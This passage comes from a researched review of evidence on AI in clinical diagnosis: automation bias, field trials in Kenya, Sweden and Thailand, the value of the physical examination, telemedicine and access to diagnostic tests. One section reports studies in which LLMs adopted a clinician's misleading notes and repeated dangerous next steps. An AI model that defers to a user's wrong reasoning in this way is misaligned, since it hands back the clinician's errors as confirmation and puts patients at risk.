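Experiments with deliberately wrong advice have found larger effects. In one that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms classified correctly fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers. But the researchers made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than systems in clinical use have.

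An AI can also mislead doctors by failing to flag a cancer. Ten British screening readers detected a median of 71 percent of certain cancers when working alone, but only 39 percent when they used AI that failed to mark those cancers. Training doesn't fully prevent over-reliance. In another trial, wrong advice from an LLM made doctors' reasoning less accurate even though they had all completed a 20-hour course on AI.

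Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from AI or from a human expert. AI could still cause more harm in total if doctors consult it much more often than they consult colleagues.

### When the doctor misleads the AI

Doctors often tell an LLM what they suspect before asking for its opinion. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested the effect using 61 published hospital cases. They ran eight models in 21 configurations, first with the case alone and then with notes presented as a clinician's reasoning.

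Expert notes, which included the right diagnosis among several possibilities, made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely on average to list it. Some of that gain came from copying the notes. Misleading notes, which left the right diagnosis out, made the models 5.4 points less likely to list it. This effect varied greatly by model, from a 29.8-point drop for OpenAI's GPT-4o to almost no change for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

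The misleading notes also recommended next steps that an inexperienced clinician might choose. Expert raters judged that some of these could lead to a patient's death. GPT-4o repeated 77.8 percent of these most dangerous steps, compared with 11.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting. Running each model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the answers reduced the average rate for the most dangerous steps from 32.1 to 5.3 percent. Telling a model that the clinician was unsure also recovered accuracy lost because of the misleading notes.

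Lopez and colleagues simulated these conversations, but Everett and colleagues saw signs of the same behaviour with real doctors. In a sample of 58 cases, they checked how often the AI's supposedly independent list included all of the doctor's first three diagnoses. It did so in 3 percent of cases when the AI answered first, and in 48 percent when it received the doctor's answer first. A doctor who shares their diagnosis before asking for a second opinion may get their own mistake back and take it as confirmation.

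Asking the AI first avoids that problem, but the doctor may then fixate on the AI's answer. In Everett's trial, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second. With a less accurate AI, the same order could do more harm than good.

### 102,059 virtual visits

Companies and researchers sometimes report concordance, which is how often an AI and a doctor agree. It does not show that either is correct. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of 102,059 virtual primary care visits. The clinician's final diagnosis was on the AI's list of possible diagnoses in 84.2 percent of visits and matched the AI's first suggestion in 60.9 percent.

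The 84.2 percent figure measures the AI's agreement with the clinicians rather than its accuracy. For the main result, the researchers treated the clinician's diagnosis as the correct answer, and the clinicians had access to the AI's list when they made that diagnosis. If the AI suggested a sinus infection and the clinician agreed, the visit counted as a match, even if the patient later turned out to have an abscessed tooth.

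Suppose a doctor and an AI, working separately, are each right about 80 of 100 patients. They are both right about 70 of them and never give the same wrong answer, so their concordance (how often they agree) is 70 percent. If the doctor starts copying all of the AI's answers, concordance rises to 100 percent, but accuracy stays at 80 percent and the doctor no longer catches any of the AI's 20 mistakes.

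Having reviewers judge both the AI's and the doctors' answers is more informative than measuring how often they agree. Ba Srada and colleagues describe a study of 461 virtual urgent-care visits in which reviewers rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1 percent of visits and the doctors' in 67.1 percent. The AI more often noticed warning signs and followed guidelines, while doctors were better at avoiding unnecessary trips to the emergency department. However, the reviewers could tell which recommendations came from the AI, and the study left out cases where the AI had low confidence.

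### Clinics in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship. Its AI Consult software sends their notes to GPT-4o during each visit. If the model finds no problem, the officer sees a green mark. The officer can choose whether to read a yellow alert but must acknowledge a red one before continuing.

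*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits in 15 clinics where about half of the clinicians had the AI software. Independent physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 records without knowing which group they came from. In the main study period, clinicians with AI made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 24 percent) and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. These figures imply about 29 diagnostic errors per 100 visits with AI and 35 without. Both rates are much higher than those in the American studies of outpatients, partly because the raters also counted faults such as missing a second condition.

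OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse it. The raters often disagreed about whether a record contained a diagnostic error (kappa 0.23), and they could judge only what the clinician had written. Since the software prompts clinicians to record more, some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8 percent of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. That difference could be due to chance, and Penda reached fewer than four in ten patients.

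The software had little effect until managers pushed clinicians to use it. In the first month, diagnostic errors fell by only 6.4 percent, which could have been chance. Penda then coached clinicians and showed them how they ranked against colleagues in resolving red alerts. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from between 35 and 40 percent to 20 percent, but stayed at about 40 percent in the comparison group, where the software ran without showing its alerts.

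*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later cluster-randomised trial at the same company's clinics. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the software. Experts judged the main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without AI (2.0 percent).

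After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23 percent lower with AI. The adjustment matters because the split between the two groups varied widely by clinic. One clinic had 585 patients in the comparison group and 90 in the AI group, while another had 401 and 1,088. But the confidence interval runs from 45 percent lower odds to 8 percent higher, so the trial does not establish a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer and one more treatment failure per 1,000 patients.

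The written diagnoses did improve. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that experts would consider the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with AI. This may not have shown up in patients' recovery partly because about 98 percent of patients avoided treatment failure with or without AI, and partly because clinicians often did not fully follow good advice. Experts judged 92 percent of 1,000 red alerts to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5 percent of these cases and partly in another 57.3 percent.

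Agweyu and colleagues describe the software as safe. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the comparison group died or were admitted to hospital, and independent reviewers blamed none of these events on the software. But the researchers acknowledge that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

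### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial provides stronger evidence from routine care. Its AI marked suspicious areas on mammograms for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Screening with AI found more cancers but could still have missed others, so the trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

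*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final result for nearly 106,000 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard double reading, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of that interval, a rate 18 percent higher with AI, was just within the non-inferiority margin of 20 percent, so the result narrowly passed.

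In Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, AI-supported screening cut radiologists' reading work by 44 percent, while its results on interval cancers were not much worse and may have been better. The paper reports "12 per cent fewer interval cancers", but the counts were 82 with AI and 93 without, and a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance.

Sensitivity rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent with AI, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI, there were 6.4 cancers found at screening and 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, and 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) is 80.5 percent. Most of the improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening. If some of these additional cancers are cases of overdiagnosis, finding them raises sensitivity without preventing any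 harm.

Sánchez suggests why AI has helped radiologists more reliably than it has helped doctors with open-ended cases. A radiologist can quickly look at a marked spot and decide whether it is suspicious. Checking a diagnosis from an LLM may take almost as much thought as making one, so doctors find it harder to tell when to accept it. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly.

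### Do doctors lose skill?

A doctor who relies on AI may become worse at working without it. The best direct evidence comes from a study of colonoscopy in four Polish centres, which Sánchez reviews. Budzyń and colleagues looked at how often 19 experienced doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The doctors found one in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent of 648 examinations in the three months after.

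The fall of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). But Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed. If doctors kept the AI for patients at higher risk, for example, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer adenomas. Sánchez also points out that the study can't show whether any loss of skill lasts or happens in other specialties.

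Even if the loss is real, patients may gain overall when doctors use the AI. In two randomised trials, it raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma, from 40.4 to 54.8 percent in one and from 20.3 to 29.1 percent in the other. The danger would be to patients whose doctors had grown used to the AI and then had to work without it, perhaps because it had failed or the doctors had moved to another hospital.

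The Kenyan clinics provide some evidence in the other direction. Korom and colleagues found that the share of visits in which the software's first check produced a red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent among clinicians who could see the alerts. It stayed between 45 and 50 percent among those who couldn't. The clinicians who saw the alerts seem to have learned to avoid common mistakes before the software pointed them out. They may also have learned to write notes in a way that avoided alerts, since managers were tracking them.

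Korom and colleagues did not test whether the clinicians' improvement lasted after they stopped using the software. Sánchez suggests that hospitals consider regularly checking how well doctors perform without AI, which would detect a loss of skill before a patient depended on that skill.

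## How much does diagnosis depend on examining the patient?

When researchers test AI on written cases, somebody else has already examined the patient. That would hardly matter if examinations seldom changed the diagnosis. Many medical students learn the saying that a careful history leads to the diagnosis 80 percent of the time, which suggests that examinations seldom change it. *A is for aphorism*, an article on such sayings, traces this one to a British outpatient study from 1975.

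### Where the 80 percent comes from

In *Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis* (1975), Hampton, Harrison and colleagues asked doctors in a general medical clinic to write down a diagnosis for each new patient after reading the family doctor's referral letter and taking the history, and again after the examination. Two months later, the researchers compared these answers with the diagnosis that the clinic had finally accepted. The diagnosis made before the examination matched the accepted one in 66 of 80 patients (83 percent). The examination helped to make the diagnosis in seven patients, and laboratory tests did so in another seven.

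Later studies found much the same. Peterson and colleagues (1992), cited in *Assessment of Clinician Diagnostic Concordance With Video Telemedicine* (Demaerschalk, Pines and colleagues, 2022), reported that the history led to the diagnosis in 76 percent of patients, the examination in 12 percent and tests in 11 percent. In India, *A study on relative contributions of the history, physical examination and investigations* (2000) found that the history led to the diagnosis in 77 of 98 patients.

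But the 1975 figures understate what examination contributed. Hampton and colleagues left out 40 patients whose family doctors had already diagnosed high blood pressure, because that diagnosis came from a physical sign. If we include those patients and credit their diagnoses to the examination, its share rises from 9 percent to 39 percent (47 of 120). Some of the referral letters also included physical findings. In two patients, the family doctor had heard a heart murmur before the clinic doctor began taking a history.

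The patients weren't emergencies either, and Hampton and colleagues warned against applying their results to people who were. The doctors also couldn't tell in advance which patients they could safely leave unexamined. They thought one patient had heart failure from high blood pressure until the examination revealed a narrowed heart valve. For 25 of the 80 patients, the examination changed the doctor's confidence, usually by raising it.

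Examination also helps doctors rule out diseases, which a count of final diagnoses doesn't capture. *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* studied how doctors form and discard diagnostic ideas during a visit. It found that examination and rapid laboratory tests added few correct ideas but did more to eliminate wrong ones.

### What doctors find by looking, listening and touching

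Some diagnoses depend almost entirely on the examination. *The Value of the Physical Examination in Modern Medicine* (Verghese and McGee, 2025) gives the examples of Parkinson's disease and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, for which there is no diagnostic blood test or scan, and of many rashes that doctors recognise on sight.

More often, a physical finding makes a disease somewhat more or less likely. The likelihood ratio measures by how much:

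odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

Verghese and McGee put the chance of pneumonia in someone with a cough and fever at about 22 percent, or odds of 0.28. Crackles in the lungs have a likelihood ratio of 2.8, so hearing them raises the odds to 0.79, or a 44 percent chance. The absence of crackles has a ratio of 0.8, which lowers the chance only to 18 percent, so a doctor who hears clear lungs can't rule out pneumonia.

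Doctors also disagree about what they see and hear when they examine a patient. Agreement on whether a patient's neck veins are swollen, a sign of heart failure, ranges from almost none (kappa 0.08) to good (0.71) in different studies. But doctors disagree about test results too. For the shadowing that suggests pneumonia on a chest X-ray, kappa is only 0.38 to 0.58.

In 2003, Reilly could find no earlier study of how often a physical examination changes what happens to a patient in hospital, so he reviewed the records of 100 patients who had come under his care over 28 days. *Physical examination in the care of medical inpatients* reports that 37 of them had a physical finding that might have been pivotal to their care. A panel agreed that the finding was pivotal for 26 of the 37. In many of those 26 patients, it led specialists to perform urgent surgery or another invasive procedure.

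Those 26 patients are a much larger share than the seven in 80 whom examination helped to diagnose in Hampton's clinic, perhaps because people in hospital are sicker. The estimate is also less reliable. Reilly was judging the value of his own examinations, and he had just started teaching students to do them. Language barriers hampered his first assessment of 28 patients, which may have made him rely more on physical signs. Even without these problems, with only 100 patients, the true rate could be anywhere from about 18 to 35 percent.

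*Inadequacies of Physical Examination as a Cause of Medical Errors* (Verghese, Charlton and colleagues, 2015) draws on 208 accounts from physicians of what happened when the examination failed. In 63 percent of the cases, nobody had done the relevant examination. In 14 percent, a doctor found the sign but misinterpreted it, and in 11 percent a doctor missed it or didn't look for it. The diagnosis was missed or late in 76 percent, and 18 percent of the patients had unnecessary treatment.

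Verghese and McGee describe diagnoses that were delayed because doctors missed physical signs. A patient with chest pain goes for cardiac catheterization, and someone notices the blistering rash of shingles on the chest only after the dye has been injected. Another patient, diagnosed with gastroenteritis, turns out to have a loop of bowel trapped in a hernia. A radiologist spots it on the X-ray the next day, but feeling the patient's groin would have revealed it sooner.

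These 208 accounts can't show how common such mistakes are. The researchers sent their survey to 5,000 physicians, according to Stanford Health Care's *The Importance of the Physical Exam*. Those with a memorable story were presumably the most likely to reply. *Diagnostic Errors and the Bedside Clinical Examination* (Clark, Derakhshan and Desai, 2018) cites systematic reviews that attribute the largest share of diagnostic errors, and possibly a majority, to inadequate history-taking and examination. This is better evidence that bedside assessment matters, but it doesn't separate the examination from the history.

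### Sudden vertigo

Suppose a man wakes up with the room spinning and starts vomiting. Hours later, in the emergency department, the spinning hasn't stopped. The likely cause is inflammation of the balance nerve in one inner ear, which is miserable but seldom dangerous. However, a stroke at the back of the brain can feel the same to him. The doctor may not be able to distinguish the two from his description alone, but can do so by examining his eye movements.

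The doctor does three short tests, known together as HINTS (head impulse, nystagmus, test of skew):

- **Head impulse.** The man stares at the doctor's nose while the doctor turns his head quickly a little to one side. If the balance nerve is damaged, his eyes move with his head and then jump back to the nose. If they stay on the nose, the nerve is probably working, and a stroke becomes more likely.
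- **Nystagmus.** His eyes drift and flick back on their own. With an inner-ear problem, the flick keeps the same direction wherever he looks. If it changes direction when he looks the other way, the doctor should suspect a stroke.
- **Skew.** The doctor covers one eye and then the other. If an eye shifts up or down when the doctor uncovers it, that also suggests a stroke.

Verghese and McGee give a likelihood ratio for stroke of 0.02 if all three tests point to the ear. The US government's patient-safety website, AHRQ PSNet, describes a slightly different set of signs, with jerky tracking of a moving object in place of skew. For that set, the ratio is 0.01 if no danger sign is present and 17.2 if any is. These ratios imply a sensitivity of about 99 percent and a specificity of about 94 percent. In two studies with a total of 185 dizzy patients, the signs were better at excluding stroke than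 the patients' first MRI scan.

These figures describe clinicians who know the technique. The jump in the head impulse test lasts a fraction of a second, so a doctor who rarely does the test could easily miss it. The table compares the published accuracy with that of a hypothetical examiner with 80 percent sensitivity and 60 percent specificity. It assumes that one in five patients with this kind of vertigo has had a stroke.

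| Per 1,000 patients, 200 of them with a stroke | Published accuracy | Less skilled examiner (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Strokes found | 198 | 160 |
| Strokes missed | 2 | 40 |
| False alarms | 46 | 320 |
| Chance of stroke after a reassuring result | 0.2% | 7.7% |

A reassuring result from a skilled examiner is good enough to send most patients home, but about one in 13 patients reassured by a less skilled examiner has had a stroke. A poorly done examination may even be worse than none if it leads the doctor not to investigate further.

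This difference may not show in the written record. In a patient with continuing vertigo, a normal head impulse test is a warning of stroke. A doctor who knows this might write "head impulse normal" as a warning, while one who doesn't might write it to mean that nothing seemed wrong. Even an LLM that can state the textbook meaning correctly may be unable to tell which kind of doctor wrote the note, or whether that doctor turned the patient's head fast enough for the test to work.

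### When the doctor can't touch the patient

Video appointments are a natural test of how much hands-on examination matters, because the doctor can see and question the patient but can't feel their abdomen or listen to their chest. The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, moved many appointments to video in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Demaerschalk and colleagues studied 2,393 patients there who had a video visit for a new problem and then an in-person visit to the same department within 90 days. The two diagnoses matched in 86.9 percent of cases.

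| Mayo Clinic patients | Video and in-person diagnoses matched |
|---|---|
| Cancers and other growths | 96.8% |
| Psychiatry and psychology clinics | 96.0% |
| All specialist clinics | 88.4% |
| Primary care | 81.3% |
| Ear, nose and throat clinics | 77.3% |
| Diseases of the ear | 64.7% |

Agreement was lower when the in-person diagnosis had required a physical examination, a biopsy or neurological tests, which is roughly what you would expect if examination matters. A psychiatrist can assess a patient mostly by talking, but a doctor can't see an eardrum through a laptop camera. The figure for ear diseases is very uncertain, though, with a confidence interval of 42 to 87 percent.

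The missing examination isn't the only possible cause of a mismatch. The in-person visit typically came four weeks later, often with test results that the video doctor had lacked, and some illnesses would have become clearer by then. The selection of patients could also have skewed the results in either direction. People with simple problems may not have come back, which would make video look less accurate than it is. Others may have had extensive tests elsewhere before coming to the Mayo Clinic, which would make video look more accurate than it is, especially for cancer.

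The 313 mismatches led to recorded harm in 36 patients, or 1.5 percent of everyone in the study. Demaerschalk and colleagues thought seeing the patient in person first might have prevented some of the harm in primary care. They did not find the same problem in the specialist clinics.

The Mayo study also lacks a control for how often two doctors disagree when both see the patient in person. CFPCLearn's *Virtual visits versus face-to-face* (2020) summarises a randomised trial that had one, in which each of 175 adults saw two different doctors. The diagnoses matched in 84 percent of cases when one visit was by video and in 80 percent when both were in person, a difference that could be due to chance. In another study of 97 adults, a review of the records three months later found the in-person diagnosis correct in 83 percent and the video diagnosis in 80 percent. Both studies are small, but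 they suggest that much of the disagreement in the Mayo study would have occurred without video.

The same is true of skin disease. *Diagnostic accuracy of teledermatology for skin diseases* (Martyin, Meznerics and colleagues, 2026) pooled the results of 139 studies. Remote and in-person diagnoses matched 76 percent of the time, while two dermatologists who both saw the patient in person agreed 85 percent of the time, so most of the 24 percent disagreement seems to come from differences between dermatologists, not from the distance. For suspected skin cancers, remote and in-person diagnoses matched 80 percent of the time when the remote doctor had magnified pictures from a dermatoscope and 67 percent of the time otherwise.

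In *Feasibility, Diagnostic Accuracy, and Satisfaction of an Acute Pediatric Video Interconsultation Model*, Castillo-Rodenas, Solanas Bacardit and colleagues (2026) had the same paediatrician assess 200 sick children in rural Catalonia by video and then immediately in person, to remove differences between doctors. A nurse stayed with the child and used a camera, a video otoscope for the ears and a digital stethoscope. Even with this help, the paediatrician could reach a safe and reliable diagnosis by video in only 129 cases (64.5 percent). In the other 71, the most common obstacle was an incomplete remote examination, followed by difficulty interpreting the stethoscope sounds.

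Touch matters less for some problems than you might think. *Agreement Between Video-Based and In-Person Assessment in Patients with Knee Pain* reports that assessors on video and in the room agreed on 43 of 45 patients, although they chose between broad categories such as tendon trouble and muscle sprain. In an audit described by CFPCLearn, actors with scripted complaints made 599 remote visits, and doctors were about as accurate by telephone as by video. The audit may understate the value of seeing the patient, because an actor pretending to have a sprained ankle has no swelling for the doctor to see.

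Doctors lose little accuracy on video for many ordinary complaints, but they lose more when the diagnosis depends on a finding the camera can't show. A text-only chatbot is at a greater disadvantage than these doctors, who could see that a patient was pale, breathless or confused even if the patient didn't mention it, and could ask anyone who worried them to come in.

### Scoring part of the job

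Critics usually object that text-based tests wrongly equate reading about a patient with diagnosing one. In the Science Media Centre's collection of reactions to the study by Brodeur and colleagues, Aldo Faisal points out that the model had no patient in front of it. Joseph Alderman, an anaesthetist and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, says that working from written information is only a small part of most doctors' jobs. They must also listen, examine the patient and decide what to investigate.

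The vertigo case shows that the problem is more than missing data, because most of the difficult work is done before the findings are written down. Suppose a test gives a model and several doctors this summary: sudden continuous vertigo, nystagmus that changes direction, normal head impulse. The model answers "stroke" and some of the doctors don't. The model has interpreted the three findings correctly, but someone else had to suspect a stroke, know which signs to look for, perform the tests properly and recognise what they saw.

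The summary also contains clues to what the first doctor was thinking. Few doctors do the head impulse test unless they are trying to tell a stroke from an inner-ear problem, so mentioning it suggests that the doctor was considering those diagnoses. Case writers select the findings further by leaving out those that turned out not to matter. The written case also can't show what the first doctor failed to check. If nobody checked for a hernia, a model that reads "abdominal pain and vomiting, abdomen soft" has no way to discover it.

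The doctors who take these tests read the same written cases as the model, so the tests are a fair comparison of reading and reasoning. But they prevent the doctors from using a skill the model lacks, which is examining the patient. A higher score for the model would be a real achievement, but we could infer little from it about who should diagnose patients in person.

This objection limits what we can conclude from AI's high scores, but it doesn't show that doctors at the bedside are safer. They might examine the patient and still reason so much worse than the model that they make more errors overall. To find out, researchers would have to start with patients nobody had examined yet. The software would take the history and choose which findings a nurse should check for, while doctors would see similar patients as usual. The researchers would then check both sets of diagnoses against what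 later happened to the patients.

### Can software do without the examination?

The studies of outpatients and video visits support the claim that the history settles most diagnoses, at least outside emergencies. Defenders of AI can reply that software can take a history too, but this is less certain, because doctors took the histories in those studies. Even if a chatbot took histories as well as Hampton's doctors did, it would have the wrong diagnosis, or none, in the 14 of 80 patients who needed an examination or a test to settle it, and it wouldn't be able to identify those patients.

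Patients who can't give a good history may be the ones who most need an examination. Marx and colleagues suggest that people with dementia, delirium or mental illness had more diagnostic errors in the Swiss hospital study partly because it is hard to get an accurate history from them. A chatbot would have the same difficulty with a confused patient, but it might do better than a doctor when the only problem is that the doctor and patient don't share a language.

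Another reply is that many doctors examine patients badly, so software loses less by not examining them than the objection assumes. This is partly true. *The value of the physical examination in clinical practice* (2017), an international survey of hospital doctors, found that 66 percent of trainees felt that no consultant ever watched them examine a patient. Verghese and McGee add that electronic records make it easy to document a complete examination after a cursory one, or none, by filling in a template or pasting an old note.

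However, poor examinations are also a problem for the software, because it has to work from the same notes. A doctor who doubts that a colleague checked the patient's reflexes can test them again, whereas the software can only request a repeat, and only if there is some reason to doubt the note.

The Swiss study provides a better argument for software. Doctors gave too little weight to a physical finding in 27 of the 52 patients with errors. Marx and colleagues could identify such failures only if someone had written the finding down, so the information was already in the record. One patient, who had become confused over two weeks, froze and twitched twice during a physiotherapy session. The doctors took several more days to order the brain-wave test that pointed to epilepsy, and the patient improved rapidly once treatment began. A program reading the notes might have connected the twitching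 with epilepsy on the first day, without examining the patient.

So software could plausibly help when doctors find a sign but fail to act on it, and it could also remind them to look. In most of the cases that Verghese and colleagues collected, nobody had done the relevant examination. A prompt to undress the patient and check the skin might have prevented some of them, but someone at the bedside would still have to follow it.

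The last reply is that "text-only" fits older tests better than current AI, since many LLMs now accept images and sound. But they have made serious mistakes with medical images. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) describes a test in which researchers showed one CT scan of a head to five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. One model mistook a stroke caused by a blocked artery for a bleed, and put it on the wrong side of the brain. Clot-dissolving drugs can save a patient with a blocked artery but kill one with a bleed. A single scan can't establish an error rate, though, and the companies have since released stronger models.

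Better image reading would answer only part of the objection. A camera could record the eye movements of a patient with vertigo, but someone or something would still have to turn the patient's head. Bedside findings can also change how an expert reads a scan. Verghese and McGee describe a patient with one abnormal pupil and a scan of the brain's arteries that looked normal. The pupil suggested that something was pressing on a nerve, so the clinicians asked the radiologist to look again, and the radiologist found an aneurysm.

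## What equipment and staff does diagnostic software need?

When an AI system orders a test in Microsoft's benchmark, it gets the result at once, even if the gatekeeper has to invent it. In a real clinic, advice about which test to order is useful only if somebody can do the test and treat what it finds.

### One blood test

Suppose a 58-year-old man comes to a rural health centre with chest pain. The nurse types his symptoms into an LLM on her phone, and it sensibly recommends an ECG and two troponin tests three hours apart.

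The nurse needs a machine for the tracing and has to know where to attach the leads. She also needs a device for the troponin test, electricity, test cartridges that haven't expired and the training to use them. If the nearest device is at the district hospital, someone has to drive the sample there and send the result back the same day. The man must also be able to stay for the second test. If the results show a heart attack, he needs drugs that the health centre may not stock and an ambulance to a hospital that can treat him.

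A chest CT requires even more: a scanner, a radiographer to operate it, a steady power supply and someone to interpret the images. Software may be able to interpret the images, but it can't provide the rest.

*Access barriers to in vitro diagnostics*, a 2026 paper on Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos and the Philippines, attributes poor access to tests in low- and middle-income countries to problems including shortages of money and trained staff, unreliable supplies, and difficulty maintaining laboratory equipment. Even where laboratories exist, results often arrive too late to guide treatment, according to *Bringing Data Analytics to the Design of Optimized Diagnostic Networks*.

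### How many people lack basic tests

About 47 percent of the world's population has little or no access to diagnostic tests, according to *The Lancet Commission on diagnostics* (Fleming, Horton and colleagues, 2021). *Diagnostic completeness*, a paper from August 2026, still relies on this estimate.

The shortage is worst in primary care. Fleming and colleagues found that in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, only about 19 percent of people could get even the simplest tests in primary care, excluding tests for HIV and malaria. In hospitals the figure was 60 to 70 percent. Medical imaging was "essentially absent outside of hospitals". For six common conditions, including diabetes, high blood pressure and tuberculosis, 35 to 62 percent of people affected had no diagnosis.

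Some published figures look much worse. *Availability of essential diagnostics in ten low-income and middle-income countries* cites an earlier study in which only 2 percent of health facilities offered all eight tests defined as essential. That standard is severe, because if every facility had an independent 60 percent chance of offering each test, only about 1.7 percent would offer all eight. The website Think Global Health reports a World Health Organization estimate that 1 percent of primary care clinics have basic diagnostic capacity. It also reports that more than 90 percent of the tests for the 20 diseases that cause the most lost years of life in poorer countries require a laboratory.

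Without tests, clinicians have to treat the most likely cause. In rural Tanzania and Uganda, fewer than 10 percent of primary care facilities can do basic microbiology, according to *Diagnostic completeness*, so clinicians often prescribe antibiotics that cover many possible infections. An LLM might help them guess better by suggesting a disease they had forgotten or identifying which feverish child needs to go to hospital that night. But if malaria, typhoid and pneumonia all fit the symptoms, better reasoning may not be enough to tell them apart. The clinic also wouldn't learn whether the guess was right, so it couldn't measure the software's error rate.

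### Eye screening in Thailand

MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) describes Google's early use of AI in 11 Thai clinics, which shows what can go wrong even when a clinic has the equipment. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retina specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, and the results could take ten weeks. Google's software could identify signs of diabetic retinopathy with more than 90 percent accuracy and was supposed to give a result in under ten minutes.

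The software rejected more than a fifth of the images as too low in quality. Google had trained it on high-quality scans, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or couldn't easily miss work. Some nurses thought the rejected images showed healthy eyes and the trips were unnecessary.

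The software also ran on remote servers, so the clinics had to upload each image. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that she and her colleagues could screen only ten in the first two hours. But another nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own, and Emma Beede, who led the fieldwork, thought the software made this nurse "unstoppable".

Rejecting a blurred image is safer than guessing, but someone has to deal with the rejected images. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that the team changed its procedure so that eye specialists reviewed these images and the patients' records before anyone had to travel. This spared some patients an unnecessary trip, but it took up the time of specialists whose workload the software was supposed to reduce. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede,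 Baylor and colleagues, 2020) recommends fieldwork in clinics before a system is widely used.

The software remained accurate. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022), Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues tested it on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. It detected 91.4 percent of cases of sight-threatening retinopathy, compared with 84.8 percent for the retina specialists who checked the same images. Specificity was about 95 percent for both. The study excluded patients if staff couldn't photograph either eye.

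In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary on the study, Yuan and Lee (2022) point out that the usual graders in Thailand's screening programme are not retina specialists. The software may therefore be further ahead of ordinary practice than the study shows. They also warn that a poorer country may not have enough specialists to treat the patients the software refers.

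In the study, 31.5 percent of patients were referred because of eye disease, unusable images or poor vision. Thailand aimed to screen 60 percent of people with diabetes, or about 2.7 million people, every year. At the same rate, that would mean about 850,000 referrals a year. General eye doctors could see many of these patients, but 200 retina specialists could not see them all.

Google has since licensed the software to companies in India and Thailand. Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings* sets a goal of six million free screenings over ten years. Google (2025) announced a Thai partnership with one of the companies, Perceptra, to screen a million underserved people. In the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, the software has screened more than 600,000 people, according to *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in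 India*. That paper explains that someone should keep checking the software's accuracy because a clinic may change how it takes photographs, a camera may drift out of adjustment, or different kinds of patients may start to come.

### From 95 percent to 15 percent

Suppose software detects 95 percent of cases of retinopathy in usable photographs. To work out how many people it helps, we also need to know how many come for screening, how many photographs are usable and how many patients see a specialist afterwards.

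*Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* reports eye screening attendance of 39.3 percent in low- and middle-income countries and 66.9 percent in rich ones. We can assume from the Thai clinics that 80 percent of photographs are usable. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a trial in Rwanda in which 51.5 percent of the patients who learned their AI result immediately went to their referral appointment.

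| Step | Share who get through | Left, out of 100 people with retinopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Comes for screening | 39.3% | 39 |
| Has a usable photograph | 80% | 31 |
| Software detects the disease | 95% | 30 |
| Goes to the referral appointment | 51.5% | 15 |

So software with a sensitivity of 95 percent gets only 15 of the 100 people to a specialist:

0.393 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.515 = 0.154

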